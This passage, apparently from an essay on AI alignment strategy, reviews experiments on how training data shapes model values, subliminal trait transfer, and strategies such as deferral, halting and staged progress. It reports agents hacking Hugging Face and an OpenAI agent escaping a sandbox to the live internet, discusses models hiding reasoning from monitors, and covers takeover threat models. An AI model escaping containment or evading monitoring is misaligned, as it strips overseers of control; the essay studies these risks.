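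The researchers also didn't test fatalist writing separately. Their filter removed science fiction, news and technical work on AI safety, and a story about a murderous computer is different from an argument that resistance is useless. Fatalist writing might have a worse effect than other writing about AI, because it presents takeover as normal, or it might have no effect.

The experiment gives safety researchers little reason to stop describing how AI could go wrong. Warnings have benefits that a test on small models can't measure, such as getting people to work on the problem. A developer who is worried about their side effects can add good examples, which in the experiment lowered average scores on tests of ability by only two to four percentage points. It's also much easier for a few companies to add documents than for everybody else to stop writing about a danger.

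However, Tice and colleagues found that the good examples didn't prevent the kind of spread that Betley and colleagues had observed.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

Companies increasingly train models on text written by other models, which is the closest thing today to a machine passing on its values. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately, using Claude to write the conversations for the advice data. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the AI's answer. Without this revision, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

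They used Claude Sonnet 4 to do the writing because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. This was sensible, but it shows that the method depends on somebody knowing which of the available teachers behaves best, and on that teacher being good enough to improve on its own first drafts.

A model whose output is used to train another can also pass on traits that nobody chose. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

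This makes it harder to keep a successor safe by reading its training data, since nobody could detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers. The effect mostly failed when the two models had different starting points, so the numbers seem to carry a trait only to a model built like the teacher. This route might therefore preserve values through many small updates and then stop working at the first thorough redesign, which is also when a definition such as "diamond" is most likely to lose its meaning.

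### From present models to self-improving ones

Together, the experiments support a modest version of the case for shaping initial conditions. Early choices affect a model, and some of the effects persist after further training. But nobody can yet produce these effects reliably. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of their stories made the difference, and nobody predicted that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour would turn out better after post-training than one that wasn't.

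Most of this evidence is about *g* in the formula *Pg* + (1 − *P*)*c*, where *g* is the chance that the first system has good goals. Developers can use it to raise *g*, for instance by training on reasons as well as actions. It is much weaker evidence about *P*, the chance that those goals persist, because the models went through only one or two later stages of training, and none of those stages strongly opposed the earlier training.

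An effect can survive one round of training and still be too weak to matter after ten. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, about 70% of the original 36-point gap was left after post-training. If every round left 70% of what remained, about 6 points would be left after five rounds and 1 point after ten. These projections are little better than a guess, because there is no good reason to expect a constant rate and the two measurements used different instructions.

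Self-improving systems might keep their values better than the models in these experiments did. A machine that understood its own values could check for drift after every change, and it would know far more about training than today's engineers do. Self-improving systems might also do worse, because a machine that redesigned itself completely might stop using the text and training methods on which all these results depend. The experiments can't settle this, since no model in them chose how to train its successor.

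A model's values may also become harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who check a model by reading its reasoning will see less of it. The earlier calculation about copying assumed a test that catches 90% of designs with the wrong values. If the test caught only half, the failure rate per generation would rise from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and the chance of getting through fifty generations without a failure would drop from 95% to about 78%.

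A more direct experiment would start with a small model whose values the researchers had measured, and have it write all the alignment training for the next model. They would repeat this for ten or twenty generations without correcting anything, and measure the values each time. They could run several chains from the same starting model to see whether the values drift randomly or in the same direction in every chain.

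## How present AI strategies deal with the horizon

Companies and governments have to choose a strategy before anyone knows how to give AI systems values that last. The main strategies differ in how much of the future they require people to predict.

### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that AI was already past the event horizon. He followed this claim with a long series of predictions, so he didn't mean that nobody could see ahead. He expects the cost of intelligence to fall to nearly the cost of electricity, and people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He finds it hard to imagine what we will have discovered by 2035. But he writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and he thinks living through it will feel manageable because people quickly get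 used to wonders.

This fits the physics quite well. According to general relativity, an astronaut who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special as she crossed the event horizon. But she could never get out again, so she could learn little from an easy crossing about how the trip would end.

Altman suggests first solving the alignment problem, which for him means being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems work towards what we collectively want in the long term. He considers social media feeds misaligned because they exploit our short-term wish to keep scrolling. Once alignment is solved, he suggests making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He admits that some things will then go badly wrong, but he trusts society to learn and adapt.

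Learning from mistakes requires very little foresight, which makes it attractive when the future is hard to predict. But people have to survive the mistakes, and in Altman's plan that depends on completing the first step, alignment, before superintelligence is ready. He doesn't explain what to do if superintelligence comes first. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply, welcomes his openness but objects that things will not be fine by default.

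### Leaving later problems to aligned AI

Some people think that once we have an aligned superintelligence, we can leave our other problems to it. This strategy, called deferral, seems to suit an unpredictable future, because nobody has to foresee the problems of the 2040s if a much smarter system will be there to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe the argument that alignment is the only problem worth working on in advance. According to this argument, a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over and our other preparations wouldn't matter, while an aligned one would solve our other problems better than we could.

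They agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs without it only helps people who need them before then. But they think other problems will arrive before superintelligence can help, or can only be solved while certain opportunities last.

| Problem | Leave it to superintelligence? | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should study it now |
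| People using AI to seize power | No | AI of intermediate ability may be enough, and whoever succeeds could control the later superintelligence |
| AI that disrupts public reasoning | No | It may arrive before AI that can help society manage it |
| Rules for outer space | No | Countries may make major new agreements by about 2027, and the last one has lasted nearly 60 years |
| Who holds power when superintelligence arrives | No | Replacing politicians and chief executives takes months or years |

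Speed makes all this harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people still think at their usual pace. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only a day to decide.

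Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the US and China each have a 50% chance of being first to build superintelligence, and the winner would control all the world's resources. They consider a deal where the winner gives the loser 20%. Suppose each values a share *s* at √*s*, so the first resources it gets matter more to it than the last.

| | Value to each country before the race | Value to the winner afterwards |
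|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Deal | 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries should sign the agreement before the race, but the winner would refuse to sign afterwards. They also need a way to bind the winner to it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise is very hard. A superintelligence could give excellent advice on drafting the agreement, but by then it could be too late to get both countries to sign.

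People can also affect how useful a superintelligent adviser will be. It might flatter a politician or challenge her, or help her pursue her own interests at everyone else's expense. Even good advice won't help if officials don't trust it or procurement rules prevent them from using it, which is already a problem for civil servants in sensitive jobs.

People who defer a problem still have to predict whether help will arrive before the problem does, even if they don't have to predict the solution. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list of challenges leaves out developments nobody has imagined, which "might be most of them". They therefore recommend measures that would help in many futures, such as better forecasting tools and more capable governments. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine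 learning researchers, because a series of modest advances might otherwise never convince people that anything serious was happening.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but it recommends preparing before that is certain. Much of the preparation would cost little if the explosion never came, and waiting for certainty could mean starting too late. This reasoning works well for training officials or studying space law, but it is weaker for measures that could backfire. Legal rights for digital minds, for instance, might give AI systems less reason to seize power or make it easier for them to gain it, so it is hard to tell whether granting those rights would do more good than harm.

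How much of our effort should go to problems other than alignment depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. Let *a* be the probability that it succeeds, and *w* the fraction of the best possible future that people would then achieve. If a misaligned superintelligence leaves us with nothing, the expected value is

a × w

If *w* is 0.6, raising *a* by one percentage point adds 0.006 to the product of the two, whatever *a* is. Raising *w* by one point adds 0.005 if *a* is 50%, but only 0.001 if *a* is 10%. An optimist about alignment should therefore take the other problems nearly as seriously as alignment, if they are equally easy to make progress on. A pessimist has a good reason to concentrate on alignment, or on stopping.

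### Stopping before the horizon

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for halting AI development in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow AI systems through training and don't choose their goals directly. A system can therefore behave well in training and still pursue a goal its makers never intended, much as natural selection shaped humans to have children and humans then invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with almost any such goal would have uses for the resources we need to live, and we would lose a fight with it.

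Yudkowsky and Soares also think testing can't solve this problem, because engineers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over. Their methods will therefore be untested on the first system strong enough to do so, and if the methods fail, nobody will get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

One proposal is an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere. Inspectors would monitor large collections of advanced chips, and the limit for unmonitored chips might be as low as eight of the best from 2024. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, and countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre if a government refused to comply. Supporters hope people would use the extra time to make humans smarter, an approach that also appealed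 to Vinge.

This argument for halting requires predicting more about the future than deferral does. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would beat us, but they claim to know that it would have the wrong goals. Someone who finds that too confident could still support a halt because nobody knows what the goals would be and the result might be irreversible. That weaker argument leaves the size of the risk open, so it is harder to defend against the objection that delay also causes deaths.

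One reply is that if AI improves gradually, lessons from the last harmless system should mostly apply to the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the two systems differ in the most important way, because a system that wants to take over has a reason to behave well only while it can't succeed. This is a serious answer, but it doesn't show that every system will want to take over, and the training experiments give mixed evidence on that point.

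Another reply is that a halt won't last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that regulation without international agreement could give an advantage to countries that ignored it. Better methods also weaken any limit on chips. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a model would need only 1/243 as much computation (3⁵ = 243), so the limit would have to be 243 times stricter to keep the same model out of reach. The treaty would therefore also need to cover research, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect new ideas.

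A halt could also make later progress more sudden. If researchers kept finding better methods while nobody trained large models, they could apply all those methods at once when the halt ended. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier might even help, because using up some of the possible improvements now would slow its fastest period. Starting earlier would help only if people used the extra time well.

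Supporters of a halt have to predict how governments will behave for decades, though they need not predict life after superintelligence. Nielsen doubted that anyone could say much about future politics.

### Going on in stages

Staged progress means developing more capable systems while testing each one and stopping when the tests go badly. Developers have to predict only how the next system will behave, which is much easier than predicting what will happen ten systems later. But they also have to recognise danger in time and be willing to stop.

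OpenAI tried this several times in 2026. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the largest planned training run would stay on hold until the company had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

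A worse surprise came on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe) was based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

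OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that frontier training no longer has live internet access, the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

During that pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that this had to be weighed against unauthorised behaviour, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

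The delayed release is how staged progress should work, because the company found a problem and held the model back. The September pause is less reassuring because OpenAI stopped in response to an escape rather than a test, although it did so at what it later called "a real competitive cost". The company's forecast about its own network was wrong, and a network is much easier to predict than a superintelligence. Developers can recover from such mistakes while the damage stays small, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a mistake will eventually do too much damage for recovery.

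OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges this difficulty. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### Whether a company will really stop

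Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used to commit the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence on safety. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular reports on overall risk and a published plan for safety work.

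According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He needed to know only that their song would stop him from thinking clearly, not what they would sing.

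This comparison gives the best argument for a fixed rule. Anthropic can't know what its next models will be like, so a threshold it writes today may be in the wrong place, and flexibility lets it correct the mistake. But it can predict quite well that competitors will put pressure on it when the time comes, and a binding rule protects against that. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version that year. Frequent revision may show that the company is learning, but outsiders then find it harder to know what would make the company stop.

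Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because it had dropped its pause commitment and partly because it was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

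That same month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. In these responses, neither company said what result would make it stop for longer than a few weeks, which is the main question for staged progress.

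Both companies say that competition makes stopping alone difficult. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting in September. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

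Altman's view had changed since 2025, when he wanted to spread superintelligence widely as soon as it was aligned. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the new post's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". From this worry, which is close to Vinge's, Altman and Brockman conclude that people should limit how far past human understanding AI can go. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

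According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), progress would be measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next words, so lower scores are better. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate perplexity without guessing what the model might do.

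But a model can become more capable without getting better at predicting text. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and prompting, are equivalent to a threefold increase in efficiency each year. A limit based only on perplexity could miss much of this improvement. Constantin also notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't.

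### Choosing by the largest regret

People who can't agree on how likely each future is can still compare strategies by how far each might fall short of the best one. A strategy's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score available there. The minimax regret rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret across the futures is smallest.

The table below applies the rule to racing, halting and staged progress. It leaves out deferral, which could be combined with any of them. The scores are invented, and regrets are in brackets.

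| Strategy | Alignment is easy | Hard but solvable | Very hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 0 (20) | 70 |
| Halting | 40 (60) | 70 (0) | 20 (0) | 60 |
| Staged progress | 80 (20) | 60 (10) | 10 (10) | 20 |

Racing does best if alignment is easy, because the benefits arrive soonest, but it fails completely in the other two futures. Halting does best in those two but falls far behind if alignment is easy. Staged progress is never the best strategy, but it comes out ahead overall because its largest gap from the best strategy, 20 points, is the smallest of the three.

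If halting instead scored 85 when alignment is easy, perhaps because Aguirre is right that AI tools could provide most of the benefits in the meantime, its largest regret would fall to 15 and it would become the preferred strategy. Any score above 80 in that cell would have the same result. Two people who agree about everything else in the table will therefore choose different strategies if one thinks a great deal would be lost by delaying and the other thinks fairly little would be.

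Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object to the last column instead. If a treaty could hold for as long as necessary, halting might score 90 when alignment is very hard. Staged progress would then have a regret of 80 in that future, and halting would have the smallest maximum regret, at 60. If they expected the treaty to collapse within a few years, they couldn't justify such a high score.

The rule also ignores probabilities, which is a drawback for anyone who has reasonable estimates of them. Under the original scores, if the probability not assigned to "easy" is split equally between the other two futures, halting has the highest expected score when the chance that alignment is easy is below 20%. Racing has the highest when that chance is above about 64%, and staged progress does in between. Minimax regret gives staged progress in every case, even for someone who is 95% sure that alignment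 is easy.

The rule shows which disagreements about the scores affect the choice, but not which scores are right. Altman, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and their critics could all fill in this table. Each score is a rough forecast of how a strategy would turn out, so someone who accepted the strong event horizon claim would have to leave the table blank.
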